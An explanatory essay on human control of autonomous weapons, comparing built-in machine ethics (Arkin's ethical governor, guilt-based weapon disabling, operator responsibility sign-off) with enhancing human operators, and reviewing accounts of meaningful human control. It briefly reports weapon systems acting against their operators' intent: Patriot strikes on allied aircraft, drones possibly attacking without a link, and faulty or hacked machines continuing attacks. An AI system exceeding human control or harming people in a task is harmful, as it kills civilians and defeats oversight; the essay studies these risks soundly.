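# Human control of autonomous weapons: replacing the operator with built-in ethics, or enhancing the operator

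## What are autonomous weapons, and what are the two proposals for controlling them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The definition depends only on these two actions, which are called the weapon's critical functions. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon as long as a person picks the target and orders the strike. A much simpler device qualifies if it performs both critical functions without human help.

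Armed forces have had autonomous weapons for decades, mostly for use against objects such as radars and incoming missiles. Image recognition now makes it practical to use them against vehicles and people as well, in places where civilians live and where soldiers often misjudge whom they may attack. There are two proposals for dealing with this. The technocratic proposal would build ethical competences into the weapon, so that it no longer depends on a fallible operator. The human-centred proposal would keep a person responsible for each use of force and enhance that person's abilities where they fall short.

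### Definitions, and the 2026 dispute

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department last revised in January 2023, and its wording has changed little since 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is, and that states have not agreed on a common definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a similar definition, which covers any weapon with autonomy in the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, including some already in service.

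Britain has used a much narrower definition. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Christian Enemark told a parliamentary committee that the British government reserved the word "autonomous" for a system capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any existing system meets that definition, so a government that adopts it can promise not to build autonomous weapons and give up very little.

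The Pentagon also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows how easily the category becomes unclear. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for them one by one, the directive does not make clear whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

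In 2026 the American definition became a political issue. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Analysts disagreed about how to update it. Just Security's article favours keeping the core definition and tightening the terms around it, above all "specific target group". In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a wider definition. They say officials reading the directive still picture a drone or missile, although the software that combines sensor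 data and assigns targets may be making the selection. They would count that software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right if it can select and engage targets without an operator.

Their case is hard to rebut on the directive's own terms, because there is no reason to limit a test based on function to the munition itself. The test would still exclude software that only recommends targets for a person to approve. Human control over such systems depends largely on what the approval involves.

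### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot fire until that person orders it to. A person is on the loop if the weapon fires by itself while the person supervises and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if no one takes part after the weapon is activated.

In the 1970s, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank marked the same boundaries on a ten-level scale of automation, which *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces and criticises. At level 5, the computer carries out an action if the human approves. At level 6, it informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". From level 7 upwards, it reports afterwards or not at all. If the supervisor of a level 6 weapon has the power to stop an attack but not enough time, the weapon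 is in practice at level 7.

The Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, is an example of a weapon with a person in the loop. It can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator *on* the loop, but in a 2023 interview cited in Just Security's article, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision once the drone has found a possible target. The person is therefore in the loop partly because of a choice about how to use the drone, which a commander could change.

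In automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system engages incoming missiles unless the operator intervenes, which puts the operator "on the loop". The system has fired on friendly aircraft and reacted to targets that did not exist. Tsamados and colleagues report that the US Army, after an investigation, admitted that its operators commonly lost track of what was in the air.

The usual example of a weapon with nobody in the loop is the Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s. It circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes. Its designers limited how long and how far it can fly. But Enemark notes that it apparently cannot call off the dive if people walk up to the radar.

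Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, may go further and use AI to find and strike targets without a radio link, though the evidence is weaker than for the Harpy. Bondar and Mande call the V2U fully autonomous, but they also say that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Outsiders often cannot tell which position a human held in a given attack. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously.

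Defense Department Directive 3000.09 puts most proposals to develop autonomous weapons through a demanding senior review, but it does not ban the weapons or require a human in the loop. The 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a much looser standard than having a human in the loop. A Defense Department official wrongly maintained, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had earlier found that the directive contains no such requirement.

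### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to attacks with all these weapons. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In a war between states, combatants are the members of the armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains, and everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian. If doubt remains about a person's status, the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as a civilian. Fighters are harder to tell from civilians when armed groups don't wear uniforms. In guidance issued in 2009, the ICRC says an attacker may target those members of an armed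 group whose continuing job is to fight.

A person's protection can also change within minutes. Civilians lose theirs only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's interpretation, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position takes a direct part, but a worker in the factory that made it does not. Combatants gain protection when they become *hors de combat* (out of the fight through capture, surrender, wounds or sickness), provided they attempt no hostile act and do not try to escape. What a person wears or carries may not show either change, so an observer has to infer it from conduct.

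Two further duties apply even when the target is lawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, but the rule doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel or suspend is hard to meet when nobody can recall the weapon.

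The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns against the harm that weapons cause, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into this debate in 2013, calling for such control over each individual attack. The word "meaningful" matters because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack without controlling it. Human control is meaningful when a person is involved enough to direct the use of force and answer for it, although governments and scholars still disagree about the criteria. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more precise, and a Senate committee drafted specific requirements in June 2026 to clarify it.

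Autonomous weapons raise worries about blame as well as control. A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. One could arise if a weapon killed civilians in a way that its makers and users did not intend, could not have foreseen and had no chance to prevent.

### The two proposals

Suppose a pilot at a remote station supervises several armed drones near a town, all on one screen. One drone's camera shows a man beside a pickup truck on the road into town, holding something long that the software labels a rifle. He could be an enemy soldier, a farmer guarding his animals, a villager who fired on a patrol ten minutes ago and has now gone home, or a fighter looking for someone to surrender to. While she studies him, a second drone reports another possible target and a third loses its radio link.

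The case is somewhat ahead of current practice. Bondar and Mande count three to six people involved in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone. But the industry wants to move in this direction, and Anduril advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator".

Under the technocratic proposal, the drones' own software would decide whether to fire. Engineers would program it with the rules of humanitarian law and any further restrictions a commander sets for the mission. Before firing, each drone would have to establish that the man is a lawful target and estimate who else is nearby. If it could not, it would hold its fire. The drone that lost its link would still follow these rules, and the pilot's own moral judgement would no longer decide the outcome. Enemark rejects this proposal but gives its supporters' reasoning fairly. They argue that people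 have a poor record of sparing civilians, and that fear and anger lie behind many atrocities. A machine feels neither and has no life to protect, so designers could make it wait in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot. If such a weapon committed fewer wrongs than people do, a state that declined to use it would owe the victims an explanation.

The human-centred proposal leaves both the decision about the man on the road and the responsibility for it with the pilot. Its supporters hold that legal obligations fall on people and cannot be handed to a machine. The ICRC adds that it is not enough for a person to have activated the weapon; what that person intended must also be closely connected to what the particular attack does. If the pilot cannot cope as she is, the proposal is to make her an enhanced operator through training, a display that highlights conflicting evidence, a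 drug that keeps her alert, or a brain–computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands and in some designs sends data back. One argument for trying this comes from Enemark, who observes that advocates of autonomous weapons compare the machine with the record of human frailty and leave out the potential for human improvement.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army officer, describes commanding a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still thinks it would be a mistake to let a machine make that decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean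 or at high altitude, but not in close combat on the ground, where soldiers must infer intent from fragments of behaviour. In 2009, he would have wanted software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions for him.

That is enhancement by interface, and his account shows its appeal. But the technocrat can take the same story as proof that a trained, experienced and conscientious officer with good information will still sometimes shoot the wrong people. A better display also would not have given him more time, and the time for such decisions is getting shorter. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that concern from a hearing in Washington in September. According to NOTUS, an AI model reportedly helped the United States orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, an average of one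 every minute and a half. Early in the same war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military facility.

Both proposals are based on this kind of evidence. If people are too slow or too flawed to judge, one proposal would move the judgement to the machine, and the other would have militaries enhance the operator.

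## When does a person have meaningful control over a weapon?

A person can be in the loop and able to prevent any attack, yet lack meaningful control because he doesn't know enough to decide which attacks to allow. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate this with an example from earlier writers, in which a man fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. He could prevent any attack by not pressing the button, but he does not know what the light means or who the target is, so he has no grounds for allowing one shot and refusing another. Roff and Moyes (2016) made the same point to delegates at the United Nations talks in Geneva, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*.

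An operator who presses a button without enough information lacks meaningful control, but people can lack it in other ways too. According to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), a person may be present and able to influence one part of an operation while the morally important part happens elsewhere. Even someone whose deliberate act affects the outcome may be in no psychological state to respond properly, or may misunderstand what the machine can do. A government cannot fix this by naming someone as the responsible operator, because criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a court may not find these in a person who only pressed the button.

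The pilot with several armed drones on one screen could easily end up in this position. Suppose the software draws a red box around the man beside the pickup truck, labels the object in his hands a rifle and prompts her to approve a strike. If she approves every red box within a few seconds, she has little more control than the man with the light bulb, even though she has video.

### Three components taken from military practice

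In a paper for a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces already control their weapons. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a combatant from a civilian. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and after launch a computer guides the missile. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff officers and commanders have usually settled on the target before the pilot takes off. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a separate order for each one. People control those systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on, and watching them, ready to switch them off.

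The two authors consider human control meaningful in all these cases, and they identify three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

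The word "enough" is deliberately modest. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, called for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They argue that a standard almost no weapon in history has met cannot show what is new about autonomy.

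They are right about "full" awareness, but if, as in their method, practices that armed forces already accept count as meaningful control, those practices will rarely fail the standard. Their examples of weapons under control include supervised air defences. Yet a footnote in the same paper cites the Patriot system, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, as a real case of the kind of error for which no human might be held responsible.

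The second component is still demanding when the target is a person. The pilot needs grounds for believing that the man is a lawful target. A picture of him holding something long does not give her those grounds, even if she decides consciously.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, base their account on theories of moral responsibility instead of military practice. They draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia or under a powerful drug may not meet the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to the operator, the interface and the weapon as a single system, and derive two necessary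 conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

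Applying the test to the man on the road means changing one fact at a time and asking whether the drone would hold its fire. The object could be a hoe, he could have dropped a rifle and raised his hands, or he could have shot at a patrol ten minutes earlier and since gone home. Software that recognises rifles reliably would pass the first case but could fail the last, because the man looks the same whether or not he has stopped fighting.

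If the pilot has to approve the strike, the test applies to her and the drone together. If she approves a strike whenever the software labels an object a rifle, the system tracks no better than it would without her. It tracks better if she compares the label with the last ten minutes of video and refuses when they conflict.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment, as with a driver who is too drunk to steer but chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Operators therefore have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

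Both kinds of understanding are hard to find in one person. Suppose the drone's engineers know that the software often mistakes farm tools for rifles at dusk, but they assume that the pilot will catch the errors and that she is responsible for the strikes. The pilot accepts this responsibility, but nobody has told her about the errors, and she trusts the software's labels. Nobody has acted with bad intent, and a person is in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a similar split between programmers and commanders leaves a responsibility gap.

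Neither condition requires a person to order each attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others insist on a human decision close to the time of every attack. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders can keep control without such a decision if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that commanders can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that commanders can in practice judge everything the procedure requires, such as whether the enemy could tamper with the weapon or whether anyone could deactivate it in time. They concluded in 2018 that the robotic weapons of the day would not be under meaningful control if they attacked without supervision in unstructured surroundings. They left open whether later weapons could be, and Wood (2025) defends that possibility in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*.

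So the definition does not rule out the technocratic proposal, and including a human is not enough for the human-centred one to pass. Meaningful control also does not make an attack lawful. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot spare civilians, and it does what she wanted, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count it as under meaningful control, and she is clearly guilty.

### Control before launch

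People exercise much of their control over a weapon before anyone looks at a target. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) collected proposals that governments, campaigners and scholars published between 2013 and 2021, and arranged their common elements in the order a commander would need them. The resulting framework centres on the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon.

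The deployer first needs awareness, which means knowing the weapon, the place where it will operate and how the two will interact, including what the enemy may do to fool or disable it. The next step is weaponeering, the military term for choosing the means to achieve an effect on a target. Kwik considers this the most powerful form of control, because a commander who cannot tell what a weapon will do can always decide not to use it. The commander then exercises context control by restricting the mission. He or she can limit the types of target, the munitions, the area and the time, keep civilians out of the area, or set the weapon to fire only if fired upon. Context control also includes a live link through which an operator can intervene.

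In the running case, these decisions fall to the officer who sends out the drones. Suppose he knows that farmers use the road at dawn, that some carry guns to protect their animals, and that the software cannot tell these farmers from fighters. He could send unarmed drones, or he could limit the armed ones to attacking tanks inside a marked area north of the town for forty minutes. He could also program any armed drone that loses its link to return without firing. With these limits, the man beside the pickup would not be a possible target, and the officer would know in advance what the third drone would do when its link failed.

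These steps are meant to make the weapon predictable. Awareness helps the commander anticipate how it is likely to behave, and context control prevents many of the situations in which it might behave otherwise. A commander who understands a system poorly can partly compensate by confining it more tightly. Kwik argues that the commander is then accountable, because the commander's knowledge and foresight satisfy the mental element of responsibility, and the decisions about which weapon to use and how to restrict it satisfy the causal element.

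That argument works well against a commander who sends out an unsuitable weapon and later blames the machine. It is weaker when the commander has taken every reasonable precaution and a drone still kills a farmer, because there may have been no reckless decision. Predictability also doesn't guarantee control over each strike. A commander might know from testing that one strike in fifty will hit the wrong person, but have no influence over which one.

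Kwik's sources contradict each other on whether meaningful control requires a live link, and Kwik leaves the question open. The answer may depend on the mission. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) argues that control is a matter of degree and varies with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines involved. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) proposes graded rules.

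### What if the reasons do not settle the matter?

The tracking condition assumes that the relevant reasons determine how the options compare. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons often fail to show either that one option is better or that the two are exactly equal. His standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. More information would not necessarily settle the choice.

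He also gives the example of soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages and bad conditions. Their commanding officer can negotiate with them or punish them, and several responses are defensible. An engineer could assign numerical weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and have a computer calculate the best response, but the answer would depend on weights the engineer made up. In such cases, telling a system to respond to the relevant reasons does not determine what it should do.

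The tracing condition also becomes harder to meet. If a system recommends one patient for an organ transplant and cites that patient's age, the doctor still does not know why the other patient was not chosen, and so cannot fully answer for the choice. The doctor may also see no basis for contesting a recommendation that is reasonable in itself, and so gradually stop making the decision herself.

For weapons, the objection applies more strongly to proportionality than to distinction. There is usually a correct answer to whether the man on the road is a lawful target, even if the pilot cannot find it out, and the law specifies what she must do when in doubt. But suppose he is a senior enemy commander and there are two children in the truck. Two conscientious officers with the same facts could disagree about whether the expected harm is excessive, and the law provides no formula for deciding.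 Someone would have to choose a rule for a drone to decide such cases by itself.

Kozlovski outlines three possible solutions and leaves them to future research. Designers could have the system detect these cases and pass them to a person. They could also build in a method of settling them, such as fixing one precise meaning for a vague standard. Or theorists could define meaningful control without making reasons central, though he doubts this would work for tracking.

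Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, cite Kozlovski without replying to him directly, but their account contains a partial answer. They write about AI agents in general, and their main example is software that handles a research leader's correspondence. She specifies in advance what the agent should pursue, what it may not do, which values it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Many of those values come from her role, such as her duty to supervise students. They accept that another reasonable person might give different instructions. On this view the agent need not find a uniquely correct answer, as long as it follows instructions that a particular person has set, can defend, and revises after inspecting the results.

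A military commander could take responsibility for a drone's instructions in the same way. But two parts of the scheme suit drones poorly. A drone that has lost its link cannot hand a hard case back to anyone, and revising the instructions after inspection does not help the people the first version killed. Baum and colleagues say that deployed agents do not yet seem to meet their requirements, and that deployment of high-risk systems should wait if those systems cannot meet them.

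### A checklist

These accounts can be summarized as five conditions for someone in the pilot's position. If nobody is in the loop, the same conditions apply to the commander before launch, and the only veto may be deciding not to send the weapon. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, so a pilot who cannot stop a strike should not be blamed for failing to stop it.

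| Condition | Question for the pilot | Could enhancement change it? | What depends on the weapon or the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Can she study the man before she has to decide? | Partly, if she can take in the scene faster | The speed of the attack and the number of drones she supervises |
| Information | Does she know enough about him and the people nearby? | Partly, through a display that shows conflicting evidence | The sensors, the intelligence and what the software leaves out |
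| Understanding | Does she know when the software fails, and that she will answer for the strike? | Largely, through training | Honest testing, a design that people can understand and clear lines of responsibility |
| Power to veto | Can she stop the strike, and will her refusal stand? | Hardly; quick reactions are useless without a working stop command | The live link, the abort function and her authority to refuse |
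| Capacity for moral judgement | Can she weigh what she sees and act on her conclusion? | Partly, if training or a drug counters fatigue without distorting her judgement | Her shifts, her workload and the pressure to approve |

An enhancement can improve one aspect of control at the expense of another. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) examines a brain–computer interface that would fire before the operator is conscious of the target. This might save time, but the operator would have no chance to judge the target. Better information can also do little good if the operator doesn't use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount contrary evidence.

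## How would a weapon with built-in ethics work?

A weapon with built-in ethics would check every strike against the laws of war before firing, so the outcome would no longer depend on an operator who may be tired, rushed or too trusting. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the most detailed version of this proposal in the 2000s with US Army funding. Software called an ethical governor would block unlawful strikes. A second program would disarm the weapon after unexpected civilian harm, and a third would require the operator to accept responsibility before the mission. Arkin and his colleagues built prototypes and tested them in simulations.

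### Why a machine might behave better than a soldier

Many war crimes have causes that would not affect a machine. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists revenge after heavy losses, contempt for the enemy, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in killing. A robot has no friends to avenge, and a commander can send it closer to an uncertain target at the risk of losing it.

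Under stress, people also tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the US Navy shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin thinks machines can avoid this error and can combine data from more sensors than a person could. A robot deployed alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence might deter them.

Arkin expects such weapons to do better than people, but not to be perfect, so showing that they would sometimes kill civilians does not refute him. Critics have to show that the weapons would do no better than soldiers, or that something matters besides the number of victims.

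His most systematic evidence about soldiers is a US Army mental health survey from the war in Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the survey team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006, and asked about ethical conduct for the first time. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

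The answers about attitudes were more alarming. Wood (2007) reported in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a fellow service member. Arkin adds that 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

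The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that the troops had not acted on such thoughts. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreating people or property, but she was right that attitudes are not crimes. The 10% figure also does not measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully.

The survey supports Arkin's view that anger is dangerous, but it also supports his opponents. Pollock credited good leadership for the troops' restraint, and the Army responded by adding more battlefield ethics to its training. Several causes on Arkin's own list are organisational faults, such as unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure to produce a high body count. Engineers can leave anger out of a machine, but the same organisation would still give the machine its instructions.

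### The ethical governor

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as an addition to a robot's ordinary control software. The ordinary software flies the drone, looks for targets and proposes strikes. The governor sits between that software and the weapons, and can allow, alter or block a strike. Arkin took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

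The governor uses two kinds of rules, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement and specify which targets the drone must attack. Each rule has a plain-English description and a logical formula that the software can evaluate. One prohibition, for example, applies when the software has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

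When the control software proposes a strike, the governor runs four checks in order:

1. **Certainty.** If the software has not identified the target with enough certainty, the drone may not attack. It can move or keep watching to find out more.
2. **Prohibitions.** A single prohibition is enough to block the strike. If an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the drone treats him as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take him prisoner.
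3. **Obligations.** At least one obligation must require the strike. Permission alone is not enough.
4. **Proportionality.** The software looks for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm within the limit for that target. If it finds none, the drone does not fire.

The third check makes the drone stricter than the law, which permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. A soldier may show mercy by sparing an enemy he could lawfully kill, but this check rules that out for the drone, which fires whenever its orders require the attack and the other checks allow it.

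One of the team's simulations recreates an event that the Associated Press reported in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone flies a set route and may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked zones. It finds enemy fighters at a funeral inside one of these zones. The control software's default is to attack any enemy it has identified, so it proposes a strike.

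The governor turns the available data into simple statements: the target is a group of fighters, the software has identified it, it is inside the zone, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The strike passes the first check but fails the second because the team classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The governor blocks the strike and gives the commander the reason. The software therefore never estimates how many mourners the attack would kill.

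The logic works, but the programmers supplied the difficult facts. They marked the cemetery on the map and assumed that the drone could tell fighters from villagers at a funeral. The restraint that the machine imitates was also originally a human decision. And the rule is simpler than the law, under which a protected site can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes.

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* compares the scenario with the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital. The comparison suggests that the design is most convincing as software that checks a target's coordinates against a list of hospitals every time, which a crew under pressure may fail to do.

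### Calculating proportionality

Another simulation tests the fourth check. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The software starts with the most effective weapon, a guided bomb, and tries every release point from which the bomb would destroy the convoy. It discards those that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition covers hospitals, and picks the remaining point that would cause the least civilian harm. If that would still be too much harm for a target of this importance, it repeats the search with a less powerful weapon. In the simulation, the software finds a release point for the bomb that spares both buildings but might kill anyone inside the taxi.

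The limit on harm comes from a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian harm. The table allows no civilian harm for the least important targets and up to a high level for the most important. The team made up these values for the demonstration.

Arkin and colleagues say the design follows a principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer, under which an attacker must reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, not just keep them to an acceptable number. The procedure falls short because it stops at the first weapon that meets the limit. It can choose a bomb that endangers the people in the taxi without checking whether a missile would spare them. In the team's invented figures, the bomb is far more likely to destroy the convoy, which is a military reason to prefer it, but choosing it on those grounds trades civilian lives for military success, and the programmers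 made that trade in advance.

### Simulated guilt

The governor can make mistakes, so the design includes an "ethical adaptor" to limit the damage afterwards. The adaptor stores a number that the team calls guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. The number rises when people criticise the drone's conduct, or when a strike does more harm than the software predicted. It cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it. As the number passes preset thresholds, the drone loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the number reaches its maximum, the drone can only observe until people review what happened or an operator overrides the restriction.

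After a harmful strike, the software multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds the results and scales the total by a factor that depends on the mission's importance. (Two further adjustment terms make no difference in the team's example.) In that example, a drone drops a guided bomb and expects no civilian harm. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the drone detects a badly damaged building. Each civilian death has a weight of 1. Deaths beyond what the target's importance allows have a weight of 50, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25. The software counts each of these two excesses as one unit. For a mission of medium importance the factor is 0.75, so the drone's guilt rises by:

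0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That is enough to disable the bombs. The drone attacks a second target with missiles and again kills more civilians than predicted. Its guilt score reaches the maximum of 100, which disables all its weapons.

The team calls the weights arbitrary, but some of the problems come from the structure of the scoring. The drone's assessment of its own strikes responds to deaths only if they were unexpected, so it would have added nothing if the software had predicted the two deaths and judged them acceptable. The same strike, with the same deaths, would also have scored 77 on a mission of low importance and only 38.5 on one of high importance. Still, a weapon that disarms itself after two bad strikes has an advantage over one that keeps repeating the same error.

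### The operator's signature

Arkin's design leaves responsibility with people. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a program called the responsibility advisor, which takes the operator through five steps before launch. The operator logs in with a military ID number and the date of their last training, then selects a mission that a commander has approved. The operator then reads and accepts each obligation to attack, along with related cases from the news, and reviews any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

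An operator can also override the governor. One person can immediately stop a strike that the governor has allowed, but two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must authorise a strike that it has blocked. In that case, the system also notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option to force a blocked strike.

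The proposed override logic is flawed because an override simply reverses the governor's decision. Suppose an operator cancels a permitted strike, and a moment later the governor withdraws permission because the target has moved next to a hospital. If the override is still active, it reverses that refusal, and the weapon can fire. A finished system would need separate commands for stopping a strike and for forcing one.

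In the team's modest test of the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the right rules for two missions. One was the cemetery mission, and the other was based on a video in which a helicopter crew shot three insurgents and then received an order to kill the one who was only wounded. The team left it to later experiments to find out whether reading such rules makes operators obey them. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use his design.

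An operator who types a name has agreed to be responsible but may not know how often the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter. The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires that kind of understanding.

### Replacing soldiers altogether

Arkin describes robots that serve alongside soldiers. In 2020, Umbrello and colleagues went further, suggesting that autonomous weapons could become the only ethical way to wage war. In the most ambitious version of this idea, ethically enhanced "smart soldiers" would take over the fighting. Engineers could program them with moral rules, let them learn from examples and corrections, or combine the two. The machines would not suffer trauma and could rescue civilians from areas contaminated by chemical weapons.

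Supporters can also argue that if both sides fought only with machines, civilians would no longer have to feed and clothe armies, and nobody would have a reason to attack them for it. This would add little legal protection, because under the ICRC's interpretation, civilians who merely produce supplies are already protected from attack. Machine armies would also need technicians, some of whom might work close enough to the fighting to lose that protection.

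Full replacement would bring new dangers. Soldiers who commit atrocities eventually tire, but a faulty or hacked machine can continue until someone notices and stops it, and the same fault may affect every machine with the same software. A person facing a child soldier might hold fire and try to disarm the child, but a machine without compassion might treat the child only as a combatant. These are objections to relying on machines alone, and they favour a combined force in which machines do what they are good at, such as precise or toxic work, and people remain responsible. Ethical conduct would then depend on how people used the machines rather than on any moral capacity in the machines.

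### Can the weapon know enough?

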